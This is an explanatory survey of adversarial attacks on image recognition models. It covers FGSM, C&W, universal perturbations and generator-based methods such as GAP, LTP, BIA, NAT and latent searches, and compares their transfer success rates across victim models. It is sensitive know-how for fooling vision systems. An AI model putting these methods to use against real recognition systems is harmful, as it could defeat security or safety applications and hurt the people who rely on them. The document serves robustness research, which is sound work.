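# Generator-based adversarial attacks on image recognition: structured patterns and images of any size

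## What is an adversarial attack on an image recognition model?

An adversarial attack on an image recognition model is a deliberate change to an image that makes the model give a wrong answer, although a person would still recognise what the image shows. Researchers call the changed image an adversarial example and the change a perturbation. An attacker can compute a perturbation from scratch for each image, or train a second neural network, called a generator, to produce perturbations.

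Researchers demonstrated adversarial attacks on spam filters in 2004, before modern image recognition, according to the US standards institute NIST (2025). In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the name "adversarial examples" for such images, which they made from every sample they tried, on every network they studied. Their comparison on handwritten digits suggests that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. With pixel values from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of them still received the right label. A computed perturbation with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.

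*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial attack by treating the human observer as another classifier. Altering the image must change the model's label but not the human's.

### The attacker's problem as a formula

Let x be the original image, y its true label, f the model and x′ the altered image. Training a model means adjusting its weights to lower a loss L, a number that is small when the model gives the true label a high probability and large when it does not. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the same number. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, state the problem in what is now the usual form:

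maximise L(f(x′), y) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

The double bars denote the size of the change, ε is the maximum size allowed, and the subscript p specifies how size is measured. The L∞ ("L-infinity") size is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 size is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An example with four grey pixels, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, shows the difference.

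| | Pixel values | L∞ size | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 120, 140, 160 | | |
| Every pixel changed by 3 | 103, 117, 143, 157 | 3 | 6 |
| One pixel changed by 6 | 106, 120, 140, 160 | 6 | 6 |

An L2 limit of 6 permits both changes, whereas an L∞ limit of 4 permits only the change that spreads itself thinly.

For photographs, *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) sets limits of 10 for L∞ and 2,000 for L2. The images had average sizes of about 250 and 50,000 by the same measures. The two limits are not equivalent. A colour image 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 values, and changing each by 10 would give an L2 size of about 3,880. Under the L2 limit, an attacker can change each value by only about 5 if the change is spread evenly, but can make larger changes by concentrating them in one region. Wang and colleagues use an L∞ limit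 of 16 on the same scale.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation for why such small changes can fool a model. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker raises each value with a positive weight by ε and lowers each value with a negative weight by ε, the sum shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of a weight. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each value changes by only ε. With weights averaging 0.01 in magnitude and pixel values between 0 and 1, changing all 150,528 values by a single grey level shifts the sum by about 5.9. Neural networks are not linear in this way, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up similarly.

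### Two baseline attacks: FGSM and C&W

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues drew from this argument, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The gradient ∇ₓL contains one number for each pixel value, positive if raising that value would raise the loss and negative if it would lower it. FGSM uses only the signs of these numbers and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient before each one and clips any change that exceeds the budget.

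Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round. Their attack, C&W for short, searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. In its L2 version, with δ for the change, it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(highest score of any other class − score of the chosen class, 0)

where the scores are the network's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities. Suppose that a picture of a cat scores 8 for "cat" and 5 for the chosen label "dog". The second term is then 3c. Once "dog" draws level the term is zero, and only the size of the change remains to be reduced. The constant c sets the balance between the two aims, and Carlini and Wagner tuned it by 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each. This is far slower than FGSM but much more economical with the image. In one extreme case they changed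 the output of Inception v3, an image classifier, by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

FGSM and C&W remain common baselines. For example, *Scale-free and Task-agnostic Attack* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compares both with its generator for images of any size.

### What the attacker knows and wants

Both baselines need gradients, so they require access to the weights of the model they run on. If that model is also the victim, meaning the model the attacker wants to fool, the attack is white-box. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the victim and can perhaps only submit images and see its outputs. NIST calls intermediate cases gray-box, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

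An attacker who cannot inspect the victim model can attack a surrogate, a model that is open to inspection, and try the result on the victim. If the attack also fools the victim, it is said to transfer. Szegedy and colleagues observed transfer between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset. A stronger white-box attack does not necessarily transfer better. Wang and colleagues made attacks on the classifier ResNet-50 and ran them on other models. On ResNet-50 itself, I-FGSM succeeded on 99.6% of images and FGSM on 49.2%. On VGG-16, another convolutional classifier, FGSM did better, succeeding on 54.6% of images compared with 36.5% for I-FGSM. Both did poorly on ViT, a classifier of a different design, where I-FGSM succeeded on 7.5% and FGSM on 11.9%.

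Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must make it give a particular one. For example, Szegedy and colleagues made a network label a series of pictures "ostrich".

The attacks described so far are image-specific, meaning that each perturbation is made for one image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools the model on most images it is added to. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built one by going through a set of images in turn. Whenever the current pattern failed on an image, they added the smallest change that would alter the label, then shrank the pattern back within the budget. A pattern computed on VGG-19 with an L∞ limit of 10 changed the labels of 77.8% of new images on that network, and of between 53.6% and 73.5% on five others. For GoogLeNet, a pattern computed from only 500 images,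 half the number of classes in the dataset, changed more than 30% of labels.

All of these are bounded attacks. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that no such distance measures human perception perfectly, and unrestricted attacks drop the limit. Gao and colleagues, for instance, maximise the same loss but require the result to look natural. Definitions of unrestricted attacks vary. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) includes any image that humans would recognise and the model gets wrong, even one generated from scratch, so bounded examples are a special case. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) instead start from an existing image and need human raters to establish that an attack succeeded. People must give the altered image the same label as the original, while the model must give it a different one. People's average rating of how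 modified the image looks must also stay within a set tolerance of their average rating for real images.

### Scoring a classifier: one attack, several numbers

A classifier outputs one label for the whole image. Even for classifiers, papers report attack success inconsistently. For example, a model might correctly label eight of ten cat pictures before the attack.

| Images | Label before the attack | Label after the attack |
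|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | cat | cat |
| 4 to 8 | cat | dog |
| 9 | dog | fox |
| 10 | fox | fox |

Accuracy, the share of correct labels, falls from 80% to 30%. The fooling rate is the share of labels that change, whether or not they were originally correct. It is 60%, because the labels of images 4 to 9 change. Wang and colleagues define attack success rate as the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong. This gives 70%, because it includes image 10, which the attack did not affect. Fazlija and colleagues count only the eight images that the model got right before the attack. The attack succeeded on five of these, or 62.5%.

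Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that accuracy and fooling rate are closely related when a model is highly accurate on clean images. With a less accurate model, an attack's score can include mistakes the attack didn't cause. Carlini and Wagner noted that if a classifier is right 80% of the time, 20% of images need no change to be misclassified. An attack that did nothing would therefore score 20% unless those images were removed first. This problem probably affects the benchmark of Wang and colleagues. Against one model hardened by training on attacked images, FGSM, I-FGSM and I-FGSM with momentum score 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6%, whereas their scores on VGG-16 range from 36.5% to 57.9%. The scores on the hardened model vary so little between attacks that they seem to reflect mistakes the model would have made anyway.

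### Scoring detection and segmentation

Other recognition models also locate objects in the image. *Mask R-CNN* (He, Gkioxari and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three tasks. In a street photograph with two overlapping cars, object detection outputs a labelled box around each car. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, so the two cars merge into one region of "car" pixels. Instance segmentation outputs a separate mask for each car, which is the exact set of pixels belonging to it.

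The scores for all three are based on intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the prediction and the truth divided by the total area they cover. If a predicted box of 10 by 10 pixels is two pixels to the left of a true box of the same size, they share 80 pixels and cover 120 in total, so the IoU is 0.67.

Mean average precision (mAP) scores detection and instance segmentation. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) sets out the calculation for COCO, a dataset with 80 categories of object:

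1. Choose an IoU threshold and match each detection to at most one true object, provided that their IoU exceeds the threshold.
2. Vary the confidence that a detection needs in order to count. At each level compute precision, the share of detections that are correct, and recall, the share of true objects found.
3. At 101 evenly spaced levels of recall, take the best precision available at that recall or higher, and average the results. This is the average precision (AP).
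4. Repeat for ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, then average over thresholds and categories.

The misplaced box passes at the four thresholds from 0.50 to 0.65 and fails at the other six. If it were the only detection of the only object, the score would be 0.40. An attack can therefore lower mAP just by shifting boxes. It can also make the model miss objects, which lowers recall, or detect false ones, which lowers precision. The score also depends on which thresholds are used. One version of Mask R-CNN scored 35.7 for its masks when averaged over the ten thresholds and 58.0 at the 0.50 threshold alone. *A Comprehensive Review of Modern Object Segmentation Approaches* (2023) warns that papers on COCO often write AP where they mean mAP.

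The usual score for semantic segmentation is mean IoU (mIoU). In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) compute IoU for each class over the whole test set as TP / (TP + FP + FN). TP is the number of pixels correctly given the class, FP the number wrongly given it, and FN the number of pixels in the class that the model missed. If 100 pixels are road and the model labels 90 as road, 80 of them correctly, the IoU is 80 / (80 + 10 + 20), or 73%. The mean covers 19 classes and excludes pixels without a clear label. Cordts and colleagues also found that using the same label map for every photograph scores roughly 10%, so a model that an attack has reduced to that score does no better than a guess that ignores the image.

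### Convolutions, generators and GANs

Most of the networks named above, both victims and generators, consist largely of convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products, and the sums form a new image. In one dimension, the filter (−1, 0, 1) turns the row 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 into 0, 40, 40, which shows where brightness rises. The same filter turns a row of ten values into eight sums. A network made only of such filters is fully convolutional, and its output grows with its input. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every input value, so it accepts only one input size.

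A generator takes numbers and outputs an image, the reverse of what a classifier does. Its input is often a latent code, a list of random numbers that determines which image comes out. Gao and colleagues draw the numbers in their codes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their generator turns them into patterns such as rain streaks or snowflakes.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator alongside a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks, not to an attack on a model. Poursaeed and colleagues kept the generator but replaced the discriminator's loss with one that rewards mistakes by the model under attack.

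## How does a neural network learn to produce attacks?

An attacker can use a generator in two ways. In a "trained attack", the attacker trains the generator to fool a surrogate model, after which a single pass through the generator turns any image into an attack. In a "latent search", the attacker takes a generator that has learned only to make realistic images or patterns, freezes its weights, and searches for a latent code whose output the victim model gets wrong.

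### Trained attacks and latent searches

In a trained attack, the attacker adjusts the generator's weights over a large set of images beforehand, so the attack itself needs no further optimisation. In a latent search, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and optimises the latent code from scratch for each image.

*The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) contains an early latent search. Given an image x of 784 pixels, the attacker looks for a latent code z such that the classifier mislabels the generated image G(z), subject to

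‖G(z) − x‖₂ / 784 ≤ 0.0051

The search targeted Defense-GAN, a defence that replaces each incoming image with a close match from its own GAN. An image that this GAN produced should pass through almost unchanged. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) measures the size of a change by the distance between latent codes instead of between images, and finds small changes by gradient descent. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) varies the latent codes of StyleGAN2, a generator of realistic images, using the victim model's outputs for a limited number of queries instead of its gradients.

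The results of a latent search tend to look natural, because the generator produces little else, but the search has fewer images to choose from. *Latent Magic* (2023) reports that the latent spaces in earlier work were coarse, and that attacks made in them were less effective than attacks on pixels. Its own latent attacks transferred better than FGSM and PGD, a version of I-FGSM that starts from a random point within the budget. But a step in latent space has no fixed size in pixels, so the comparison was not between equal budgets.

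Trained attacks are much faster to run. Poursaeed and colleagues report 0.28 milliseconds per image for a generator aimed at Inception v3, whereas C&W can take several minutes. The 0.28 milliseconds may be too low, because on the same type of graphics card their generator took 336 milliseconds for a street scene with only about six times as many pixels as Inception v3's usual input.

*PAR-AdvGAN* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared speeds more systematically. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the trained generator produced 335.5 images per second, FGSM 176.5 and PGD 5.5. With the slower Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, FGSM fell to 76.1 and PGD to 2.1, but the generator still produced 332.8 because the attacker no longer has to run the surrogate after training.

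Most of the computation happens during training. One typical run, described below as BIA, goes once through 1.2 million photographs in batches of 16, which makes 75,000 weight updates. That much computation is wasteful for attacking ten images, but spread over a million images it is small. A latent search skips this training and can use the same frozen generator against any victim model, but every step of every search runs both the generator and a classifier, and a gradient-based search must also backpropagate through both.

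### Generative Adversarial Perturbations, step by step

The method of Poursaeed and colleagues, usually shortened to GAP, is a trained attack with a universal and an image-dependent version. To make a universal perturbation, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. **Input.** Draw a random pattern Z once, with the same dimensions as the images and every value between 0 and 1, and keep it throughout.
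2. **Network.** Pass Z through the generator, written f_Θ, where Θ stands for its weights. Poursaeed and colleagues tried two designs. A U-Net shrinks its input and enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. A ResNet generator also shrinks and enlarges, with a chain of residual blocks in between, each of which adds a correction to its own input. The ResNet generator did better in most experiments.
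3. **Scaling.** Multiply the output by min(1, ε / ‖f_Θ(Z)‖ₚ). If the largest change is 25 and the limit is 10, every value shrinks to 40% of what it was. An output already within the limit stays as it is.
4. **Clipping.** Add the result to a training image and cut off values outside the valid range. A pixel at 250 that should rise by 10 stops at 255.
5. **Loss.** Run the altered image through the model under attack, compute the fooling loss, and adjust the generator's weights to lower it. The attacked model's own weights stay fixed.

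Steps 2 to 5 repeat over many images. In the image-dependent version, the photograph replaces Z, so each image gets its own perturbation.

The fooling loss starts from the cross-entropy H, which for a classifier is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to a particular class. For an untargeted attack that class is the true one, and the generator minimises

−log H(k(x̂), true class)

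where x̂ is the altered image and k(x̂) the model's list of probabilities. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a cat picture. Then H is 0.105 and the loss is 2.25. If the probability drops to 0.1, the loss falls by 3.08, but a further drop from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers it by only another 0.69. The outer logarithm therefore directs training towards images that the model still gets right, and away from those it already gets badly wrong.

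A targeted attack replaces the true class with the chosen one and drops the minus sign, so the generator minimises log H, which raises the target's probability. Poursaeed and colleagues also ran untargeted attacks this way, using the class the model considered least likely as the target, and the results were about as good. When they added a discriminator's loss, as in an ordinary GAN, the attack got worse.

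To fool several models at once, the attacker feeds the altered image to all of them and minimises a weighted sum:

λ₁·loss₁ + λ₂·loss₂ + … + λₘ·lossₘ

with weights λ that depend on how hard each model is to fool. Training against VGG-16 and VGG-19 together gave a universal pattern that changed 54.1% of labels on ResNet-152. Patterns from the two models separately changed 52.2% and 49.0%. The gain is small, perhaps because the two VGG networks are so alike that the second adds little.

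The natural comparison for the universal version is the iterative method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which builds its pattern image by image. With an L2 limit of 2,000, the two methods had these fooling rates on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

| | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 93.9% | 94.9% | 79.5% |
| Iterative method | 90.3% | 84.5% | 88.5% |

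GAP does better than the iterative method on the two VGG networks but nine points worse on ResNet-152. The pattern it learned on ResNet-152 also transferred badly, with fooling rates of 31.9% on VGG-16 and 30.6% on VGG-19. Under an L∞ limit of 10, Poursaeed and colleagues report leads of 4.9 points on VGG-16 and 2.3 on VGG-19, and give no result for ResNet-152. A third lead, 82.7% against 78.9%, compares GAP on Inception v3 with the iterative method on GoogLeNet, an older network. The evidence for GAP's advantage over the iterative method therefore comes from two closely related classifiers.

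On VGG-16, with the same L∞ limit of 10, the image-dependent generator changed 80.8% of labels, compared with 83.7% for the universal pattern. The shortfall must come from the training, because a generator that receives the image could in principle ignore it and output the universal pattern every time. Access to the image helped a great deal in targeted attacks on Inception v3. Over ten randomly chosen target classes, the image-dependent version produced the target label 89.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the universal version.

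The fixed input Z was also a weakness. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, trained the same kind of generator with either one fixed noise pattern or many random ones. In a version with about half the weights, the fixed pattern lowered the accuracy of unknown victim models by 14.3 points, while the random patterns lowered it by 20.5. They suspect that a generator with a single input overfits to the surrogate.

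### From output labels to internal features

GAP's loss depends only on the surrogate's output probabilities. Later methods use similar generators but change what the loss measures.

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, still based the loss on the classifier's output. Their method, CDA, subtracts the clean image's scores from the altered image's scores before computing the cross-entropy. Suppose an altered picture of a cat scores 5 for "cat" and 5 for "dog". Ordinary cross-entropy is then 0.69, whatever the original scored. CDA's "relativistic" cross-entropy is 6.0 if the original scored 8 and 2, but only 0.97 if it scored 5.5 and 5. This loss grows with how far the attack has moved the scores, and also gives the generator larger gradients.

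CDA also enforces the limit differently. It cuts off each pixel value at ε above or below the original, rather than shrinking the whole perturbation. With a limit of 10, shrinking turns changes of 25 and 5 into 10 and 2, whereas cutting off leaves 10 and 5, so the perturbation uses more of the allowed change.

With paintings as training images and ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the relativistic loss raised fooling rates on four other classifiers by 6.9 to 8.8 points. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) repeats Naseer and colleagues' explanation that the contrast between clean and altered images provides a signal independent of the training data. In later comparisons, the loss appears less important than it did in these results.

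The larger change was to measure the attack inside the surrogate. A convolutional classifier processes an image in layers, and each layer outputs a stack of feature maps, one for each filter, recording where in the image that filter responds. Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a generator to disturb the maps in a middle layer. Their method, LTP, maximises

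‖f_ℓ(x) − f_ℓ(x̂)‖²

where f_ℓ(x) stands for all the feature values at layer ℓ, and the double bars mean that the differences are squared and added up. If four feature values change from 1, 0, 3, 2 to 4, 0, 3, 0, the result is 9 + 4 = 13. No label appears in the formula, so the attacker does not need to know what the training images show.

Nakka and Salzmann gave a reason why this should transfer. They visualised what the filters in several networks respond to. Filters near the input respond to colours and edges, and an attack on them needs a larger perturbation. Those near the output respond to whole objects and differ with the network's design and task. Filters in the middle mostly respond to textures, and these filters look similar across networks. A perturbation that disrupts a texture filter in the surrogate will therefore probably disrupt a similar one in the victim, and the error then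 propagates to the predicted label.

Their results fit this account. The feature loss did not help against the surrogate itself. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, LTP changed 99.3% of labels and GAP changed 99.9%. Against other models, LTP changed 86.8% of labels on average across five surrogates, compared with 76.5% for CDA and 73.5% for GAP. An attacker using LTP has to choose the layer. Nakka and Salzmann tried about five blocks of layers per surrogate and found that the best choice did not depend on which model was attacked.

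The same experiments weaken the case for the relativistic loss. Naseer and colleagues had compared their 99.6% for CDA on VGG-16 with the 80.8% that Poursaeed and colleagues first published for GAP. In Nakka and Salzmann's tests, GAP reached 99.9%, so most of that difference came from something other than the loss, possibly from how each method enforces the limit. With paintings as training images, CDA clearly outperformed GAP when the surrogate was VGG-16 or ResNet-152, but their average rates were within a percentage point of each other with three other surrogates.

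*Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) also attacks a middle layer, but targets victim models trained on different subjects. Its method, BIA, minimises the cosine similarity between the clean and altered features, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. In the example above, doubling all four values gives a squared distance of 14, compared with 13 for the other change. But doubling keeps the proportions the same, so the cosine similarity stays at 1, while the other change lowers it to 0.69. BIA therefore favours only changes in the proportions of the features. Two optional additions are meant to help the attack work on unfamiliar data. One randomly shifts the brightness and contrast of the training images to imitate other datasets. The other averages the feature maps to find where the object is and gives those positions more weight.

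With VGG-16 as the surrogate and an L∞ limit of 10, BIA lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, from 93.8% to 57.4%, while CDA lowered it to 66.4%. BIA had less effect on SVHN, a dataset with a different kind of image, where accuracy fell from 96.0% to 90.4%.

A targeted attack must move an image's features towards the target class, because moving them away from "cat" does not necessarily bring them closer to "dog". *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) replaces the target label with 1,300 pictures of the target class. The generator learns to alter ordinary photographs so that, as a group, they match the distribution of those pictures. Another term in the loss compares how the images in each group relate to their neighbours.

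### One generator for each neuron

In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) looked at which features an LTP generator disturbs. In one layer of VGG-16, 424 of the 512 feature maps hardly changed. The few maps with the largest changes all responded to similar circular textures, and the generator put nearly the same pattern on every image. How well such an attack works depends on how much the victim model relies on one concept.

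NAT, short for Neuron Attack for Transferability, trains a separate generator for each feature map, which Nakka and Alahi call a neuron. The loss is LTP's squared distance, restricted to map j:

‖f_ℓʲ(x) − f_ℓʲ(x̂)‖²

Training 512 generators in full would have taken too long, so Nakka and Alahi first trained each one for 15 minutes on about 3% of ImageNet's training images, which took 128 hours in total. They ranked the generators by how well they fooled another classifier, DenseNet-121, and then trained the best 40 on all the training images. An attacker allowed several attempts uses these 40 in order of rank, and the attack counts as successful if any attempt fools the victim.

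The cross-domain test used nine victim models that classify birds, cars or aircraft. All generators learned from ImageNet with VGG-16 as the surrogate, under an L∞ limit of 10. The victim models averaged 90.8% accuracy without an attack.

| Attack | What the loss measures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GAP | Output probabilities | 69.8% |
| CDA | Output relative to the clean image | 70.7% |
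| BIA | All features, cosine similarity | 50.9% |
| LTP | All features, squared distance | 50.1% |
| NAT, 1 attempt | One feature map | 40.9% |
| NAT, 10 attempts | One feature map each | 18.0% |
| NAT, 40 attempts | One feature map each | 12.4% |

Computing the loss on features instead of outputs takes off about 20 points, while the choice between the two output losses, or between the two feature losses, hardly matters. A single attempt with NAT takes off another nine points. The table leaves out BIA's additions, but in nearly the same test, Zhang, Li and colleagues reported 40.7% for BIA with its weighting by position, as good as one attempt with NAT.

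The figures for 10 and 40 attempts describe a stronger attacker, who can submit several images and learn which worked. The other methods had one attempt each, so the table does not show how much they would have gained from more. The attempts also tend to fail on the same images, some of which seem to resist most of the patterns. If ten equally strong attacks failed independently, fewer than 1% of images would survive all ten on any of the nine victim models, but on average 18% did.

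Nakka and Alahi also tested 41 victim models trained on ImageNet itself. The scores for these models are fooling rates, so a higher score means a stronger attack.

| Attack | 16 convolutional networks | 7 transformers | 18 hybrid or efficient designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 59.2% | 16.0% | 27.2% |
| LTP | 71.5% | 15.5% | 35.4% |
| NAT, 1 attempt | 84.0% | 25.0% | 53.6% |
| NAT, 10 attempts | 93.9% | 44.9% | 74.1% |
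| NAT, 40 attempts | 96.2% | 53.5% | 79.1% |

A transformer relates all parts of an image to one another through self-attention, instead of sliding filters across it. LTP did no better than GAP on the seven transformers. The argument that networks share their middle features therefore seems to hold mainly among convolutional networks, the kind whose filters Nakka and Salzmann had compared.

### How much does the attacker know about the victim's training?

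In most tests of transfer, the surrogate and the victim are trained on the same images and use the same set of labels. Jalwana and colleagues object that an attacker with no access to the victim would know neither the images nor the labels, so published success rates overstate the danger.

To measure the effect, they collected about two million images from sources such as Flickr and Google, and trained surrogates on 2, 14 or 25 classes of these images. They trained GAP's generator and the lighter version against these surrogates, then used the trained generators to attack ImageNet classifiers. For comparison, they repeated the attack with surrogates trained on ImageNet. The numbers are the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points.

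| Surrogates used together | Separate images, 25 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

The shared knowledge made a difference of 4 to 14 points. The number of surrogates and the range of their classes mattered more. With a single two-class surrogate, the attack lowered the victims' accuracy by only 20.5 points, compared with 33.6 points when three such surrogates were used together.

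The experiment does not isolate the effect of shared data, because the ImageNet surrogates also had far more classes and training images. The attacker in the other condition also had some relevant knowledge, since the generators learned from six categories, such as tanks and koalas, and Jalwana and colleagues tested them on the same six. An attacker who did not know what kinds of object to expect might do worse.

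Naseer and colleagues had already tried a harder test, using a classifier of chest X-rays as the surrogate and comics as the training images. The generator changed 33.7% of ResNet-50's labels under an L∞ limit of 10, compared with 18.1% for random noise within the same limit. Their best-known result, a success rate of about 99% for generators trained on paintings or cartoons, comes from attacks that still used an ImageNet classifier as the surrogate.

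Nakka and Salzmann's results help to separate the two kinds of knowledge. With ImageNet surrogates and ImageNet training images, LTP changed an average of 86.8% of labels on other models. With comics as the training images, the average was 88.6%, so the attacker lost nothing by not having the victim's data. When the X-ray classifier replaced the ImageNet surrogates and the training images were still comics, the average fell to 70.3%. For LTP, at least, what the surrogate has learned matters more than which images the generator is trained on, provided that those images are similar enough to the victim's. Training on chest X-rays gave much lower rates, even with ImageNet surrogates.

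## Why do generated perturbations look like textures rather than noise?

A perturbation that a generator has learned over many images usually shows repeated shapes when its contrast is increased. Poursaeed and colleagues' universal pattern for VGG-16, made under an L2 limit of 2,000, had a bird-like shape in the top left corner. Their pattern for VGG-19, made under an L∞ limit of 10, covered the whole image. In their targeted attacks, the patterns contained shapes that resembled the target class.

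The type of limit probably explains where the pattern appears, since an attacker can gain from concentrating the change in one region only under an L2 limit. But Poursaeed and colleagues also used different generators for the two patterns, a U-Net under the L2 limit and a ResNet generator under the L∞ limit, so the limit may not be the only reason for the difference.

Neither limit explains why the change is organised. There are several likely causes, and more than one may apply. A pattern that must work on many pictures may need to contain features of its own. The generator may tend to produce smooth or repeated output. Recognition models may also be especially sensitive to textures, whatever produces them.

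### A pattern for many images needs its own features

A perturbation made for one photograph can exploit that photograph's details, for example by weakening the edges that mark a cat's ear. A universal pattern has to work on photographs with different edges in different places, so it cannot rely on such details. It can instead push the model towards a wrong answer by containing something the model responds to strongly.

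*Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (2021) reports a test of whether classifiers recognise anything in a generated pattern without a photograph. A generator trained against Inception v3 produced targeted patterns for 1,000 images. Other classifiers then received the patterns alone, scaled up to the normal range of pixel values. The average confidence in the target class was 0.46 for DenseNet, 0.44 for Inception v4 and 0.35 for ResNet-152. For perturbations from I-FGSM with momentum, which works on one image at a time, it was below 0.01.

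This comparison changes two things, since the generated patterns came from a neural network and from training on many images. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe a case that separates the two in *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation*. They computed a universal pattern against ResNet-50 without a generator, by directly adjusting the pattern's pixel values to raise the loss over 1,000 training images. The pattern still looked like coral, most clearly in its four corners. ResNet-50 labelled the pattern itself "coral" and tended to give the same label to photographs with the pattern added. Training over many images is therefore enough to produce a class-like texture.

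Nakka and Alahi offer evidence about what determines which texture appears. An LTP generator puts a circular texture on every image, and the few feature maps it disturbs most respond to similar textures. That is only a correlation, but their own attack, NAT, in effect tests the cause. They kept the generator design, surrogate, layer and training images the same and changed only the feature map in the loss, and the texture changed too. Attacking map 241 gave roughly the circular pattern of LTP and BIA, while attacking other maps gave different textures, although some of the generators may have targeted similar features.

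The feature under attack therefore determines the texture, at least in this layer of VGG-16. The choice of feature also affects how well the attack transfers. One generator's texture was the most effective against 23 of the 41 ImageNet victim models, and other textures did better against the rest.

### What does the generator contribute?

A convolutional generator applies the same filters at every position, so similar regions of its input produce similar regions of output. The random input that Poursaeed and colleagues used for universal patterns has the same statistics everywhere, which makes a repeated texture a natural result. However, the coral pattern was made without a generator, and the NAT generators share a single design but produce many textures. The design may therefore make textures easier to learn, but it does not determine which texture a generator produces.

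The evidence that generative networks favour smooth output is more direct. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, carried out a latent search using part of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. This part consists of an encoder that compresses an image into a latent code and a decoder that turns the code back into an image. The attack, LTA for short, works as follows:

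1. Encode the photograph.
2. Decode the current code, and apply four random combinations of resizing and cropping to the result.
3. Compute the surrogate's average loss on the four versions, and subtract a penalty for pixel changes larger than 16 on the 0–255 scale.
4. Adjust the code to raise this total.
5. After every tenth adjustment, slightly blur the difference between the current code and the original one.

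Steps 2 to 4 run 150 times, with both the encoder and the decoder frozen.

Shaar and colleagues then analysed the frequencies in the perturbations for 100 images, using a Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves. Low frequencies are gradual changes across many pixels, and high frequencies are rapid changes from one pixel to the next. LTA's perturbations had more of their energy in low frequencies than those of any other attack in the comparison, including several that adjust pixels directly. They also followed the shape of the object instead of spreading evenly over the image. The decoder can therefore account for smoothness, but a preference for smooth output does not explain repetition, because LTA's perturbations are not repeated textures.

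Shaar and colleagues also argue that the low frequencies make the attack transfer. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LTA succeeded on 89.9% of attempts on average, compared with 83.4% for the best rival, P2FA. On ViT, the transformer, LTA reached 71.3%, and the best rival on that model reached 49.5%.

Their ablation, in which they switched parts of the method on and off, complicates this argument. The last column gives the root-mean-square change per pixel value, calculated from their image-quality scores.

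| Version of LTA | Average attack success | Typical change, 0–255 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Latent search alone | 96.8% | 25.9 |
| Latent search with blurring | 82.0% | 18.1 |
| Full method without blurring | 98.2% | 26.2 |
| Full method | 89.9% | 19.7 |

Adding blurring to the latent search alone lowered transfer by 14.8 points, and more blurring lowered it further. Blurring should make the perturbation smoother, so if lower frequencies always transferred better, it should have raised transfer. But blurring also made the perturbation smaller, which would weaken any attack, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

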